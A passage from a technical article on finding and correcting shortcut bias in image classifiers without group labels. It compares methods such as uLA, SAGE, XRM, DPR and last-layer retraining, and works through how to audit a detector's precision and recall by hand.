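In uLA, one frozen probe supplies both the training correction and the validation groups. In SAGE, the same clustering determines which training images to add and what counts as balanced. If the probe or the clusters follow pose instead of background, training will even out performance across poses and validation will show that it succeeded. Tsirigotis and colleagues also use uLA's validation criterion to choose how long to train the probe, so each candidate probe helps define the groups on which it is judged.

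The same thing happens on a smaller scale when the proxy is only incomplete. Suppose a validation set has 500 waterbirds, 25 of them on land, and the probe identifies 13 of those. The other 12 are grouped with the 475 waterbirds on water, making 487 that seem aligned. A model that gets all 12 wrong loses only about 2.5 points of accuracy in that group.

*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) warns of a similar problem in statistics: if the same estimate is used both to set the size of a correction and to judge the result, the remaining bias looks too small. Its remedy is independent data. For flags, new images only partly solve the problem, because a probe that follows pose will also do so on new images. The check also needs groups from a different source, such as another encoder or, better, a person.

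XRM's internal criterion, the number of changed labels, can mislead. Pezeshki and colleagues built two coloured-digit datasets that have identical training data once the environments are merged, so this count can't distinguish them. XRM with group DRO reached 71% test accuracy, compared with 37% for ERM, when shape defined the label, but 57%, compared with 85% for ERM, when colour defined it.

### A small audit by hand

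To check a detector's flags without group labels, someone first has to decide what the shortcut is. Comparing flagged with unflagged images of the same class may suggest it. In CIFAR-10, which has no group labels, the planes that XRM left unflagged were usually in blue skies and the deer on green landscapes, while the flagged planes and deer were less typical. The flags should then be scored on a fresh random sample that excludes the images used to identify the shortcut.

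If 40 of 100 randomly chosen flags turn out to be bias-conflicting, the estimated precision is 40%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.4 · 0.6 / 100) = 0.096

or about 10 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes about four times as many inspections. It helps to mix in unflagged images and hide which are which, because an inspector who expects a conflicting image is more likely to see one.

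Recall is harder to estimate because the missed images are scattered among the 9,500 unflagged ones. If 1% of those are conflicting, inspecting 300 will turn up about three. That suggests 95 missed images, and with 200 correct flags (40% of 500), recall is 200/295, or 68%. But finding three in 300 is compatible with a true rate of 0.2% to 2.9%, or 20 to 275 missed images. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 91%, even if the 200 is exact.

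Finding nothing in 300 inspections does not prove that nothing is missing, since this happens about 5% of the time even when the true rate is 1%. If the detector gives scores, inspecting more of the images just below the threshold is more efficient, as long as the estimate weights each score range by its size. Each class needs its own sample, because recall pooled across classes can mislead.

### What imperfect flags do to training

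The imaginary Waterbirds detector with 80% recall and 50% precision flags 384 images, of which 192 are conflicting. The other 48 conflicting images are among the 4,411 unflagged ones, where they make up 1.1%. If training gives the flagged images as much total weight as all the others, the conflicting share becomes

(50% + 1.1%) / 2 = 25.5%

up from 5%, even though half the flags are wrong. Changing precision and recall separately has quite different effects:

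| Precision | Recall | Conflicting images flagged | Conflicting share of the weight | Weight per flagged image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 192 | 25.5% | 11.5 |
| 50% | 40% | 96 | 26.6% | 24.0 |
| 25% | 80% | 192 | 13.1% | 5.2 |

Halving recall leaves the share almost unchanged, but the network trains on half as many different conflicting images, each with about twice the weight, so it can memorise them more easily. Halving precision roughly halves the share. Recall therefore matters more when conflicting images are scarce and varied. With 40% recall, for example, only about 22 of the 56 waterbirds on land might be left to learn from. This assumes the false flags are correctly labelled aligned images, which only dilute the effect. That is also why the blurring method's many false flags did so little damage.

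False flags do harm when the flagged examples are mislabelled. If all 192 false flags in the first row were mislabelled, wrong labels would carry 25% of the training weight instead of 4%. In that case it is worth giving up some recall for precision, or having someone check every flag. False flags can also concentrate in a group that is already large, as with the blond women in CelebA. On data without a shortcut, every flag is false. *Learning from Failure* lost more than 20 points of accuracy on such data.

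A method can avoid the yes-or-no decision altogether. Han and colleagues propose DPR, which draws each training image with a probability proportional to

1 − p

where p is the probability that a deliberately biased network gives to the recorded label. They derive this from the aim of lowering whichever average loss is higher, that of the aligned images or that of the conflicting ones. For the conflicting loss to be the higher one, the second network has to start out biased, so DPR initialises it with the first. It also varies the images' colours and angles, because repeating a few conflicting images adds no variety. On BFFHQ, where 0.5% of the training images are conflicting, accuracy on conflicting test images was about 21% higher than with ERM.

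DPR has no threshold, but its sampling depends on how confident the biased network is. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 for every conflicting image in Waterbirds. If that probability is 0.99 for the aligned images, 83% of the images drawn will be conflicting. If it is 0.9, only 32% will be. DPR has a temperature setting to adjust these probabilities, but that setting also has to be chosen without group labels.

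### Retraining only the last layer

Flags can guide the training of a whole network or only its last layer. DFR retrains only the last layer, using a group-balanced held-out set, on the assumption that the ERM network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight.

Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out set is as skewed as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both sets while holding the amount of data fixed. Last-layer retraining generally beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They attribute the earlier successes to hidden balancing. AFR, for example, weights each held-out example by

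exp(−γp) / n

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, n is the size of the example's class and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.1 counts 30 times as much as one of the same class at p = 0.95. Retraining the last layer therefore doesn't replace flags, but it needs them, or a graded version of them, only for the held-out set.

That makes checking much less work. A fifth of the Waterbirds training set is 959 images, and the imaginary detector would flag about 77 of them. One person could look at all 77 and discard the false flags. The first network also hasn't trained on these images, so it can't have memorised the exceptions among them. The drawback is that a fifth of the data contains only about 11 waterbirds on land.

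Training the whole network on reweighted examples can fail even when the flags are perfect. When Hill and colleagues used true group labels to weight minority groups more heavily or sample them more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell sharply during training. Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size avoided the drop. Last-layer retraining is more stable because the embeddings don't change. Retraining the last layer on only class-balanced held-out data could repair a CelebA network that class weighting had damaged.

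SAGE allows an indirect comparison of the two approaches, since its version of the first adds images rather than reweighting existing ones. Adding its generated images to the training set and retraining the whole network raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 44.6% to 49.8%. Retraining only the last layer on the generated balanced set gave up to 82.6%, and doing both gave 85.7%. In the same order, the three methods gave 77.5%, 88.6% and 89.5% on Waterbirds, and 70.3%, 73.4% and 79.1% on MetaShift. Full training is still necessary when the network has not learned the core feature, because a new last layer can only use features the network already has.

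Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a small set of group-labelled examples can retrain the last layer very effectively, so using such labels only to tune a label-free method wastes them. The same applies to the audit, whose 400 inspections produce 400 group labels, about 43 of them for conflicting images. Someone could use these labels to retrain the last layer or choose between models, but would then need to inspect new images to measure the result.
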